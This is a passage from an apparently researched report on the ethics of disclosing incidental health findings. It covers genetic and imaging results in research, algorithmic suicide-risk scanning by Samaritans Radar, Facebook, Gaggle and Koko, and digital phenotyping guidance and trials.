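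The two theories usually give the same practical answer, but they can differ on disclaimers. Miller and colleagues think it would be wrong for a professional to ignore a serious health problem even if a consent form said he accepted no responsibility for incidental findings. Graham and colleagues reply that the plumber's duty to report termites depends on what the homeowner entrusted to him, and that he would have no such duty if she had told him to look only at the pipes. They think an organization can limit its duties by making clear at the start what it will and will not look after. This seems fair only if people understand the limits before they agree, which a sentence buried in a long form would not ensure.

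#### Cost and false hope

A duty to help participants could make research unaffordable. In interviews for *'Guidance should have been there 15 years ago'*, people involved in health research in Malawi all supported researchers taking some responsibility for ancillary care, but some opposed making it obligatory. A health official warned that the higher funding standard would be hard to sustain. According to *A chronological discourse analysis of ancillary care provision in guidance documents*, the international body CIOMS later issued the first guidelines to clearly recognize such care as an obligation, in 2021.

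Richardson's strength test takes the burden on researchers into account. Miller and colleagues set a lower minimum. They argue that researchers must disclose what they find and should help with referrals if that takes little effort, but need not provide non-emergency care themselves. Telling someone which kind of doctor to see takes very little effort.

They also worry that doing more for participants could encourage the therapeutic misconception. If a study had a radiologist read every scan, volunteers might mistake it for a free check-up and misunderstand what they were agreeing to. Clear consent forms can reduce that risk, and the risk is a better argument against routine screening than against reporting a tumor that a researcher has already seen.

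Richardson and Belsky wrote in 2004 that researchers who scan brains should generally have the scans read diagnostically. In his later paper, Richardson gave "an unqualified 'no'" when asking whether researchers must look for incidental findings. He argued that the duty to help compensates participants for giving up some privacy, and that searching for more findings would take away more of it. He still allowed for specialist readings, but for a different reason, which is that an untrained researcher who sees something odd is more likely to raise a false alarm.

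Richardson was harsher about researchers who deliberately avoid seeing findings. Researchers may have good reasons to use software that displays only the organ they are studying, but he wrote that doing so solely to avoid responsibility would be like getting drunk at the beach so as not to have to rescue anyone.

### Genetics and the duty to look

Clinical geneticists went further than researchers and created a duty to search. In 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued a list of genes for clinical laboratories to check. It defended the list by arguing that clinicians and laboratories have a duty to prevent harm by warning patients, and that this duty outweighs a patient's preference not to know. After objections, it let patients decline the search from 2014. By 2025 the list had 84 genes.

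The duty to look applies to clinical laboratories and not to research, but researchers have borrowed the list as a definition of what counts as actionable. *Developing a genetic return of results service core* describes a service that returns a research result only if it meets four conditions:

- A certified laboratory, or its equivalent, has confirmed the result.
- Experts agree that the variant causes disease in the population tested.
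- The participant can do something beneficial about it, a condition that harmful variants in the ACMG's genes automatically satisfy.
- The participant gave informed consent.

These conditions are close to those of 1999, except for consent. According to Graham and colleagues, about 3% of people have a reportable variant in a selected list of genes, so most participants would receive no bad news.

Certification had been a problem for years. In the United States, only certified laboratories may issue genetic results for clinical use, and many research laboratories are not certified. Wolf and colleagues noted that, for about 20% of the conditions in one database, only research laboratories offered a test. A researcher could therefore find a dangerous variant and have no lawful way to confirm it.

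*Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* (2018), a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, covered results from tests on human samples. It recommended a quality system for research laboratories and changes to the regulations so that more laboratories could return results. It also moved away from fixed thresholds, recommending that researchers and ethics boards decide study by study, weighing the value of a result to participants against the risks and practical difficulty of returning it. That value could include personal meaning as well as medical use.

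Opinion had already been moving toward disclosure. *A Systematic Review of the Management of Incidental Findings in Genomic Research* (Ewuoso, 2016) examined 19 studies of what researchers, ethics boards, patients and the public wanted. In 17 of them, most respondents thought participants should receive incidental findings. All 19 studies came from the United States or Canada, so they are weak evidence of opinion elsewhere. Ewuoso notes, for instance, that a Nigerian could lose their inheritance and their place in the community if a finding revealed misattributed paternity.

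### The right not to know

*Ethics of Future Disclosure of Individual Risk Information* notes that the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine gives everyone a right to any information collected about their health. The convention also requires others to respect a person's wish not to be informed. For example, someone whose parent died of an incurable inherited disease may reasonably prefer uncertainty to a test result that would dominate the rest of their life.

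Miller and colleagues would honor a participant's refusal to be told about findings, though they cite evidence that few people refuse. Wolf and colleagues mostly agree, but hesitate when the finding is a grave condition that doctors could treat. They suggest asking the participant again, without revealing the finding, to confirm that they want to refuse even information of great importance to their health. But anyone who is asked again will suspect that the researchers have found something, so it is better to ask participants in detail at the start what they would want to be told.

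In two of the studies that Ewuoso reviewed, some professionals wanted to disclose serious and preventable conditions even if the participant had refused to hear about them. Wolf and colleagues allow this only for children. A parent cannot refuse to hear about a child's grave or life-threatening condition that needs a clinician's attention, because the parent is responsible for acting on it.

### Findings in stored data

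Many researchers never meet the people they study because they work with samples or records that someone else collected, often years earlier and without names. Researchers cannot report a finding to someone if nobody can trace the sample back to that person. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission distinguished these untraceable samples from coded ones, whose donors can still be contacted.

Wolf and colleagues say researchers should not remove identities merely to avoid the question of telling participants what they find. When contact is possible, they would limit it to findings of strong net benefit, since being contacted again can be disruptive and an old finding may no longer matter. The original researchers are usually the best people to contact the participant, who has already met them. The same high standard may suit patients whose records were used in research without their consent,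 because they may not know a study took place.

Experts disagree about who is responsible for telling donors about findings. A 26-member committee funded by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that biobanks, which store samples and data for research, and the researchers who use them should share the job of contacting donors, according to Luiggi's *My DNA, My Results*. Graham and colleagues argue that researchers who only use stored data have no such duty. These researchers have no relationship with the donors, who gave their data to benefit society, not to entrust a stranger with their health. A data scientist who trains a machine-learning system on old chest scans could not recognize a tumor anyway, and requiring her to hire someone who could would be too demanding.

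Graham and colleagues argue that a biobank's duties depend on what it offered participants. UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, tells people when they join that it will not report their individual results from later research. deCODE, an Icelandic company with genetic and other health data from nearly two-thirds of the country's adults, lets participants look up selected genetic results on a secure website. Graham and colleagues consider both policies acceptable because participants know what to expect.

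### What happened to people who learned their results

UK Biobank does report some findings that staff notice during a scan, so researchers could measure the consequences. In *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (2017), Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues compared two ways of checking scans of the brain, heart and body from the first 1,000 people. In UK Biobank's method, the radiographer taking the scan flags anything that looks serious and a radiologist confirms it. In the other, radiologists review every scan.

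| Among 1,000 participants | Radiographer flags, radiologist confirms | Radiologist reviews every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 5 | 21 |
| Share of findings that proved serious | 28% | 12% |

The last row gives the positive predictive value of each method, the share of flagged people who have the problem. Full review found 16 serious conditions that the radiographers missed, but it also alarmed 158 people who turned out to have nothing serious. About 90% of people who received a finding had further medical assessment, about 17% reported an effect on their emotional well-being, and about 9% on their finances. Gibson and colleagues concluded that UK Biobank was justified in keeping the lighter method, to limit the burden on participants and the health service. That is a defensible choice for a research project, although it means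 that some serious conditions will be missed.

So most alarms were false, even with trained staff and good scanners. The figures don't show whether disclosure improved anyone's health, because nobody compared participants who received a finding with similar people who did not.

*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) did make that comparison for distress, in a randomized trial of 162 healthy adults who had a parent with the disease. All of them took a test for the gene variant in Wolf's "possible net benefit" category. The researchers told 111 participants their results and did not tell the other 51. Over the following year, the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, depression or distress about the test.

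This is good evidence that people can cope with unwelcome genetic news, but conditions in the trial were favorable. The participants had volunteered to learn their results and received genetic counseling, and the researchers excluded people with severe anxiety or depression. Even in this group, those who were more distressed before the test were more likely to have emotional difficulties after learning the result.

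*Disclosure of clinically actionable genetic variants to thoracic aortic dissection biobank participants* likewise reports little distress among people who received results that could change their medical care. Participants also understood their results well. The study was not a trial, and returning the results took significant time and money.

There is less reason for confidence when the finding concerns mental illness. In *Use of next generation sequencing technologies in research and beyond*, Jaitovich Groisman, Mathieu and Godard (2012) reviewed the ethics of genetic research on bipolar disorder and cited concerns that learning of a predisposition to a psychiatric illness could damage a person's self-image, cause anxiety or depression, or even set off the first symptoms. It could also expose the person to stigma at work. The review does not measure how often these possible harms occur.

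The review also raises doubts about how well consent works for people with bipolar disorder. They may have more trouble making decisions during a manic episode than when their mood is stable, and in one study they confused research with treatment. Jaitovich Groisman and colleagues recommend specially trained staff and more genetic counseling, when people agree to take part and when they receive their results.

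## 2014 to 2023: social networks, search engines and schools begin scanning for suicide risk

Clinicians and researchers have duties because they took someone on as a patient or a participant. Social networks had no such relationship with the users they began scanning for suicide risk. People were already writing about suicide online, the companies already stored what they wrote, and software made it easy to search. As Cheon and colleagues explain, US law lets an online provider disclose a user's private messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This permission does not give the provider a clinician's duties.

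*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (Marks 2019) divides the field in two. "Medical suicide prediction" uses patient records and must follow health privacy law, and research on it needs an ethics board's approval. "Social suicide prediction" uses posts, purchases and app activity, with almost no regulation. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, using the records of 5,167 adults, predicted suicide attempts much better than chance. Models like theirs still made so many errors that health systems mainly kept them for research, while Facebook, which had no medical records and few rules to follow, was already sending police to people's homes.

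### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar on October 29, 2014. It was a free Twitter plug-in that let people monitor each other's accounts. The software compared tweets with a list of keywords and phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the tweet to whoever had signed up to monitor that account, with a link to advice on offering support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's tweet they had missed.

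Samaritans let people sign up for an email alert when someone else's tweets suggested that person was struggling. It did not ask the people being monitored for consent or tell them about the monitoring. Critics, including Twitter users from the mental health community, warned that people would start to censor their tweets and lose a place where they had found support. A bully could also sign up as easily as a friend and learn when the target was struggling.

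The charity at first argued that data protection law probably exempted the app because lives were at stake. It suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after its launch, and apologized a week later. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

Although the tweets were public, Radar did harm by picking out a user's worst moments and sending them to someone the user had not chosen. The evidence for doing this was also weak. Samaritans relied on a 2013 study that found an association between rates of at-risk tweeting and suicide rates, which does not show that the person who wrote a particular tweet is in danger.

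### Facebook

Facebook had long let users report posts that worried them. After it introduced live video in 2016, dozens of people broadcast suicide attempts. In 2017 the company added software that finds worrying posts without waiting for a report.

*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains how Facebook's software looked for posts that suggested suicide risk. Searching for words like "kill" and "die" flagged too many people complaining about homework. The engineers got better results by training the software on posts that users had reported but Facebook's reviewers had judged harmless, since these most resembled posts that showed a real risk. The software scored both the post and the comments under it. A comment like "Tell me where you are" suggested more urgency than "I'm here for you". The software also used the day and time, because experts say people often contemplate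 suicide in the early morning and on Sundays.

A reviewer then read the post. If the person seemed at risk, Facebook showed them helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. In serious cases, it could ask local authorities for a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is safe.

The number of these visits grew quickly. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 in a month from the new software, and Card counted over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Here’s why Facebook’s suicide-screening tool is used in the US*. Meta (2026), as the company is now called, reported over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025. These totals may not be comparable, since some may include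 posts that other users reported. They also don't show how many of the people were suicidal or what happened when help arrived.

Facebook did not use the software in the European Union, explaining that data protection law there restricts the collection of personal health details, according to the health care research firm Advisory Board (2019). Users outside the EU could not opt out. CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns* reports that when American critics raised privacy concerns, the company said it was not collecting health data, because the technology did not measure anything about a person's mental health. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since the software makes the same inference wherever the user lives.

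### The argument over consent and the police

Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, argued in *Ethics, transparency, and public health* (2019) that Facebook's scanning for suicide risk should meet the standards of clinical research, with informed consent and review by outside experts. Torous told CNN that the average user might not even realize the scanning was happening.

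Marks was more worried about accuracy. Facebook had no data on actual suicides, so it trained its software on users' reports and its own reviewers' decisions. The software may therefore have learned to identify posts that alarm people rather than people in danger. When Marks asked whether Facebook tracked the outcomes of wellness checks, a spokeswoman replied that "most of the time we do not know the outcome", because first responders usually keep it confidential.

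Without data on what later happened to people, Facebook could not know how often its reviewers had judged them correctly. Suicidal thoughts also usually do not lead to an attempt. In 2015, 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide and about 1.4 million attempted it.

The harm a false positive causes depends on the response. Greg Simon, who studies suicide prediction from medical records, compares a false positive to a needless blind-spot warning in a car, which does little harm because the driver just waits before changing lanes. Marks accepts the comparison when the response is a suggestion to see a counselor, but not when it is a visit from the police. In January 2018, police in Kansas shot and killed John Albers, a high school student, after a caller said he had threatened suicide on a video call. That May, officers entered Chelsea Manning's apartment with guns drawn because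 people reported her tweets.

Worried people prompted both of those visits, so the visits show the danger of wellness checks in general, not of Facebook's software. Marks also describes an Ohio case in which Facebook itself warned the police about a woman. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but officers told her they would take her to a hospital against her will if she refused to go. Such cases are more troubling because the Pennsylvania study of emergency hospitalization found that it harmed people whom doctors disagreed about hospitalizing.

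Police powers also differ by country. At the time, Singapore could imprison people for up to a year for attempting suicide. In Mumbai, police reportedly went to a young man's home after a Facebook alert, and Indian law lets police authorize involuntary psychiatric intervention, according to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*.

Marks concluded in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that this monitoring had high risks and unclear benefits, and that Facebook should do less of it. In his longer article, he recommends letting users opt out and delete predictions about themselves. He also proposes independent review and says companies could favor counseling referrals over police visits.

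Facebook's engineers rejected the medical comparison. "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis," said Dan Muriello, who worked on the tools. In *Ethics and artificial intelligence*, Pawson, Muriello and colleagues (2018) described the competing values they had tried to balance. No outside body had to approve the balance they chose, and Facebook's internal ethics board reviewed projects only when the company asked it to.

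The legal scholar James Toomey defended the company more fully in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, arguing that finding someone who is about to attempt suicide is an emergency service, not medicine. Friends and neighbors already call the police when they are worried, and health privacy law does not stop them. They raise false alarms and miss people too, so in his view Facebook's software only has to do somewhat better than they do. Toomey also opposes asking people to opt in, because those who didn't would probably be more likely to be suicidal.

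Toomey is right that noticing a cry for help doesn't make a platform a hospital. But he admits he has "no idea how effective the algorithm is", and his case depends on the algorithm doing better than a neighbor would. A neighbor also knows the person and calls about one case, whereas Facebook had over two billion users, so even a small error rate could affect many people. His objection to opting in doesn't apply to telling people about the monitoring. Facebook could have told every user that it scanned for suicide risk, and told flagged users afterward what it had done, without letting anyone opt out.

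Meta still runs the system, now on Instagram as well as Facebook. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says the company can use the technology to get people help "in many countries". Meta is also building a similar referral system for conversations with its chatbot.

### Cancer in search logs

Unlike people who post on Facebook, people who type symptoms into a search engine usually don't expect anyone to read what they write, and it may reveal an illness they don't know they have. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs* (2016), John Paparrizos, Ryen White and Eric Horvitz looked for people whose Bing searches suggested a recent diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, then examined the same people's searches from earlier months. From these, their model identified 5% to 15% of the cases, with a false positive rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

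Even those rates could produce more false alarms than correct ones, because the disease is rare. Suppose 100 searchers in every million are about to receive the diagnosis. At the strictest setting, the model would find five of them and wrongly flag about ten other people. At the loosest setting, it would find 15 and wrongly flag about 100. The researchers also had no medical records to confirm the diagnoses, which they inferred from searches.

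Elad Yom-Tov, another Microsoft researcher, gave people more choice. In *Screening for Cancer Using a Learning Internet Advertising System*, he used search ads to invite people to complete a clinical questionnaire about symptoms. Their past searches predicted their results only modestly.

Under the research rules, it is hard to say whether a search company should tell a user about such a finding. Cancer is serious enough to disclose, and earlier treatment might help. But Wolf and colleagues would have researchers verify a finding first, and the company has no scan for a specialist to check. It could still tell the user that a particular combination of symptoms is worth discussing with a doctor. That would be honest about how little the company knows, but it would still worry some healthy people.

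### School monitoring

Schools had a stronger claim to intervene, because they are responsible for their students. Many US districts bought software such as Gaggle, which scans what students write and store in their school accounts. Gaggle's staff review what the software flags and alert the school, and they may call the police if the danger seems imminent and nobody at the school answers. Students need these accounts for class, so they can hardly refuse the scanning.

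The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. These figures cover every kind of alert, so they do not show what share of the suicide-risk alerts were correct. One photography class was called to the principal's office because the software had wrongly detected nudity in the students' pictures. Another student came to the school's attention over a college essay that contained the words "mental health".

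Some school staff say, plausibly, that such alerts have led them to students in real danger. But in 2023 the research organization RAND found no comprehensive studies of how these programs affect youth suicide prevention. Schools have an advantage over Facebook because a counselor can talk to the student the same day and find out whether the alert was right.

### Asking the flagged person: the Koko trials

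Koko, an online service on which users help each other manage negative emotions, was anonymous and recorded no names or locations. When its software flagged a post, Koko immediately messaged the author to ask what was wrong, and the author could reply that they were not in crisis.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) used this system to test whether a short message could persuade people to contact a crisis service. Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups as they signed up in August and September 2017. The software later flagged posts by 1,580 of them for possible risk of serious and imminent physical harm, with moderators helping in uncertain cases.

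Trained coders found crisis language in 90% of the posts the software flagged, but only 65.5% of the flagged users said they were in crisis. About 18% said Koko had misclassified them, and about 17% had been writing about someone else. Some of the denials were probably untrue, because 40.7% of the people who said they were not in crisis and later answered a follow-up survey reported using a crisis service.

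Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services. Koko asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". The others could choose reasons for their reluctance from a menu and read a short reply. Among reluctant users, 53.1% said they just wanted to chat and 42.5% said they did not want anyone to call the police. Koko told the second group that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The users' answers suggest that Facebook's approach has a drawback that wellness-check totals don't measure, since people who fear the police may avoid any service that might call them.

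Koko sent a follow-up survey five hours later. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group, or one more person for every 11 who received the treatment. However, 59% of participants never replied. If none of them used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%.

The outcome was also self-reported, and one of the three researchers, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko. The trial did not measure whether anyone felt better or later attempted suicide. It did not test whether flagging people helps, because Koko flagged both groups and gave both the list of services.

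A Dutch trial with a similar design did not find the same benefit. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people taking a self-test on the national suicide prevention helpline's website. They randomized 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to contact the helpline. One group received a message tailored to their reason for not calling, and the other received general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked through to the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored message did slightly increase how likely people said they were to call later.

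The two trials measured different things, which may explain why their results differed. The Dutch researchers recorded whether people clicked immediately, while Koko asked people hours later what they had done. The Dutch control group also answered the question about barriers, whereas Koko's did not, so perhaps being asked about barriers helps more than the reply people receive. On this evidence, such messages cost little to send and may slightly increase the use of crisis services, but nobody has shown that they prevent suicide attempts.

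The trials also differed in how they obtained consent. The Dutch participants read an information page and agreed to take part. Koko's users had accepted terms that let the company collect their posts and share them for research. A later Koko experiment drew much more criticism, according to a Motherboard article that downes.ca reproduces. The researchers ran it as "nonhuman subjects research", without the usual protections for participants, and experts' descriptions ranged from "distasteful" to "inexcusable". Morris replied that social media companies were doing too little for people at risk, and that participants might have declined if asked for consent. The Dutch trial is some evidence that people will consent, though its participants had already chosen to take a test for suicidal thoughts.

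Koko has since become a nonprofit. It helps users write a personal safety plan and hopes to reach 10,000 young people a day, according to Good Good Good's *Meet the Nonprofit Helping Teens Find Mental Health Help On Social Media*.

### Consent, recipient and follow-up

None of the deployed systems asked people for specific consent to look for signs of suicide risk. They differed much more in who learned that a person had been flagged and whether anyone found out if the flag was correct.

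| System | Consent | Who learned of the flag | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | None, and no notice | Anyone who had signed up to monitor the account | Left to the recipient |
| Facebook | No specific consent and no opt-out | Reviewers, often the user, and sometimes the police | Facebook usually did not learn the outcome |
| Gaggle | The school decided | School staff and sometimes the police | Staff could talk to the student |
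| Koko | General terms of use | The user and sometimes moderators | Koko asked the user at once, and again hours later in the first trial |

Koko's approach came closest to following the research rules, because it told the user before anyone else and the user could correct a mistake. But unlike Facebook, Koko did not know who its users were, so it could not send help to someone in immediate danger who ignored its message.

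## 2018 to 2024: findings about the mind from phones and questionnaires

Facebook's software looked for suicide risk in posts that people had chosen to write. A smartphone records things its owner never meant to communicate, such as how fast they type, where they go and when they stop moving at night. Psychiatric researchers try to infer people's mental states from these records, which they call digital phenotyping. (A phenotype is a person's observable traits, as opposed to their genes.) Deep phenotyping adds brain scans, genetic tests and clinical interviews.

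*Issues and opportunities of digital phenotyping* (Pizzoli, Monzani and colleagues, 2023) divides the data into active and passive. Active data come from people who answer questions about their mood or complete a test. Passive data accumulate without effort from the person, and researchers have used them to predict relapses in schizophrenia and depression. A chatbot conversation falls in between, because the user writes deliberately but usually not to have their mental health assessed.

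Software turns the data into a probability, which someone may then have to use to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hospitalize a patient. *Data mining for health* (Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues, 2018) asks whether a consumer app would have the same obligation as a medical professional to report a user's high suicide risk, but leaves the question open.

The evidence for these predictions is still limited. *Digital phenotyping and digital monitoring technologies for relapse detection in mental health*, a 2026 review, covers 22 studies, 17 of which reported positive results. But several were pilots, and many measured whether people would use the technology, which is weak evidence that it predicts relapses correctly.

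### Three cases for the usual rule

Kim, Hsu and colleagues, in *Incidental Findings in Deep Phenotyping Research*, a 2021 post that they later developed into a paper for the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, imagined a study of what leads people to relapse or overdose. It has three participants:

- A 51-year-old woman has been sober for six months. The software tracks how close she is to bars and liquor stores, and she asks the researchers to text her when she is near one so that she can take another route.
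- A 26-year-old man relapses after two years of sobriety, goes to work drunk and loses his job. His survey answers, disorganized texts, location and sensor data might have revealed this at the time, and he later wishes that someone had contacted him.
- A 35-year-old man left the hospital two weeks ago after nearly dying of an opioid overdose. His phone is now in the place where he overdosed, and his wearable sensor shows that his breathing has slowed sharply.

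Kim and colleagues identify four features of such findings. They are specific, because the data show where and when something happened and how long it lasted. They are actionable, because someone can respond while it is still happening. They are numerous, because each additional data stream produces more. They are probabilistic, because an algorithm infers them from many observations.

According to Kim and colleagues, experts in genetics and medical imaging increasingly agree that, at a minimum, researchers must disclose a finding if the participant has consented and disclosure offers "clear medical benefits". This rule does not sort the three cases well.

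The woman proposed the warnings herself, which goes beyond consenting to them, and her location is fairly certain. But nobody knows whether a text message will steer her away from a bar or remind her of a drink at a bad moment. The researchers can't promise a clear medical benefit, but it would be strange to refuse her for that reason when the risk is small and she has decided she wants the help.

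The man who relapsed had not asked anyone to contact him, and decided only afterward that he would have liked it. An offer of help might have been useful to him, but he would have learned nothing from the finding itself, because he already knew he was drinking. He lost a job, which is not obviously a medical matter.

Disclosure would do the most good in the overdose case, where consent is hardest to get because the man may be unconscious. A loose sensor could produce the same reading as an overdose. Wolf and colleagues would have a specialist check a research finding before anyone acts on it, but the man could die during the check. The researchers should call an ambulance, because a needless call does far less harm than a death.

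Kim and colleagues give more general reasons why the rule fails. Researchers cannot discuss every possible finding with participants at enrollment, and machine learning may produce findings that nobody foresaw. Requiring findings to be actionable excludes very little when the data arrive in real time. Certainty depends on the accuracy of an algorithm that the study is still testing, and the algorithm may work better for some people than for others. The consent problem can be partly solved, though, by asking participants at the start what they would want the team to do about findings it can foresee, such as an overdose in a study of overdoses.

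US law would rarely settle the matter for the researchers. Twenty-five states require health professionals to report suspected drug use during pregnancy, for example, but most reporting laws cover people acting in their professional role, which probably excludes a doctor doing research. Child abuse may be an exception, since 18 states require everyone to report it. The United States has no general duty to rescue, and researchers usually have no legal duty to put participants' interests first. A researcher who also treats the participant does have that duty and may have to disclose an important finding.

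A participant could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the researchers had a duty to report, that they failed to report, and that this failure caused the participant's injury. The court would look for a professional standard of care, and Kim and colleagues found no consensus on one for deep phenotyping. A standard could emerge without new legislation if researchers agreed on what to do.

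### Guidance on individual findings

For *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* (2021), Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. They interviewed 24 people, 17 of whom completed the final survey. The panel strongly agreed that developers must evaluate their algorithms thoroughly, including how often they produce false positives and false negatives. The panel also wanted consent forms to explain, at a sixth-grade reading level, what someone could infer from the data and who would see the reports. But it offered no specific rules for returning results to individuals beyond what the consent discussion should cover, because the details seemed to depend too much on the application.

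*An Ethics Checklist for Digital Health Research in Psychiatry* (Shen, Silverman and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 questions for research teams. Eight concern findings about individuals, including whether the study will produce anything actionable, how often participants will receive results, whether there is a procedure for contacting a participant's clinicians, and at what point the team will intervene to prevent harm. Under the checklist, a team should not go ahead until it can answer "yes" or "pending" to every question. Allowing "pending" weakens the checklist considerably, because a study could start before anyone has decided what to do about a suicidal participant.

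Two of their examples show how hard the decisions can be. In the first, an algorithm predicts that a participant is 72% more likely to have a manic episode in the coming year. This is a relative risk of 1.72, below the 2.0 that the NHLBI working group required in 2004 before researchers reported a genetic result. If one person in 100 would otherwise have an episode, a 72% increase means fewer than two in 100 would.

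In the second example, a participant has spent three hours at a bar, sent 20 texts in five minutes, and is on a bridge at 2 a.m. Shen and colleagues want the team to have decided beforehand whether to intervene. The participant may be in danger or may be walking home in the middle of an argument. A phone call could show which is true, but more data analysis probably could not.

An expert group with funding from the National Institute of Mental Health then developed a framework for returning results. The Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, whose faculty took part, called it the first guidance of its kind. *Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Shen, Baum and colleagues, 2023) presents the framework, which separates data from results. A phone's movement readings are raw data, and the number of hours someone slept is processed data. Interpreting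 that number, for instance by comparing it with the person's usual sleep, turns it into a result. By the same reasoning, a chat transcript is raw data, a count of messages sent after midnight is processed data, and "possibly manic" is a result. Shen and colleagues advise more caution about returning results that software produced without human review.

Shen and colleagues also explain why the rules from genetics are not enough. Unlike a gene, a person's mood or behavior can change when they are told about it, and not always in the way the researcher intended. Researchers could also return such results every week or every hour. Severe mental illness can impair judgment and self-awareness, so a person in a manic episode may be least able to use the finding when it matters most.

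### When an answer suggests suicide risk

Researchers came closest to a common standard on suicide risk. Many studies now send participants short surveys on their phones several times a day, so a researcher may learn that someone wants to die while that person still feels that way. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with personal experience of suicidality what researchers should do in such cases. The panel met for a day between two anonymous surveys, and 21 people completed the second. Nock and colleagues counted 70% agreement as consensus.

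The experts could not agree on how to sort people into low, moderate, high and imminent risk, but they agreed on asking how much the person wants to die, whether they intend to, and whether they have a plan and access to the means. Nock and colleagues caution that even people who report high levels of suicidal thinking are not necessarily likely to act on it, and that researchers are conducting these studies partly to learn how to predict who will.

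For participants at low or moderate risk, most of the panel thought it was enough to send an automated message suggesting they contact a crisis line, a clinician or someone they trust. For those at high risk, 94% wanted a member of the research team to contact the participant directly and assess the danger. The panel wanted each participant to agree on a personal plan beforehand, including what the team would do if the participant did not reply. Only half supported asking the police for a wellness check. Some called this a last resort, partly because police use force more often against people from racial and ethnic minorities.

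The panel agreed that a team should respond to imminent risk within 12 hours of learning about it. If the software cannot send automatic alerts, the panel thought it enough for someone to read the answers every weekday. A participant who reports a suicide plan on Friday night might therefore hear nothing until Monday. The experts partly made up for this by all agreeing that the consent process should tell participants not to rely on the monitoring to keep them safe, and that an answer could lead the team to break confidentiality.

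Studies differ widely in how they respond to signs of suicide risk. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a study in China, participants rated their suicidal thoughts from 0 to 6. Any score above 4, or any report of self-harm, triggered an automatic message to the research team, and an investigator contacted the participant within 15 minutes. If the participant didn't answer after another 15 minutes, the team called their parents. Under a 2025 protocol for a study of adolescents who use cannabis, *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, clinicians are available throughout the survey periods.

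*SIMON* cited the panel's guidance but ruled out responding to risk in real time, because there was no agreed way to identify acute risk and the app uploaded answers only when the phone had Wi-Fi. Instead, the app showed everyone helpline details several times over the four weeks. *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* never asks for participants' names, which protects their privacy but makes it much harder to send anyone help.

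A fast response can also make answers less honest, because participants who know that a high score brings a phone call have a reason to choose a lower one. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting people every time they report injuring themselves would defeat the purpose of the study and might discourage them from reporting it. Some experts on the 2020 panel had a similar worry about explaining the monitoring in detail, although 76% favored doing so.

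These predictions are reasonable, but none of these sources measures how many people answer less honestly. The best hint comes from Koko, where many flagged users avoided contacting a crisis service because they feared a call to the police. If that is typical, people may hide less from a researcher who promises a phone call than from one who might send the police.

### Trials of telling people they may be depressed

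All of this guidance assumes that a sound finding is worth returning if the person can do something about it. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening* (Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues, 2024) describes DISCOVER, a trial in Germany that tested this assumption for depression. The researchers screened 4,878 adults online with the PHQ-9, nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks that give a score from 0 to 27. Of these adults, 1,178 scored at least 10, the usual threshold for possible depression, and had no recent diagnosis or treatment.

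They randomly assigned these people to three groups. People in the first group did not learn their results. The second group saw a standard page reporting "significant depressive symptoms", with advice to see a professional, a link for booking an appointment and information about treatment. The third saw a version that mentioned each person's symptoms and took account of their treatment preferences, insurance and location.

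| Outcome | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score after six months | 3.4 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Started psychotherapy or antidepressants within six months | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| Sought help from a doctor or therapist within six months | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Suicidal thoughts worse after one month | 6.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |

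All groups improved by about the same amount, and the small differences in treatment and help-seeking could easily be due to chance. Given the trial's size, a large average benefit is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

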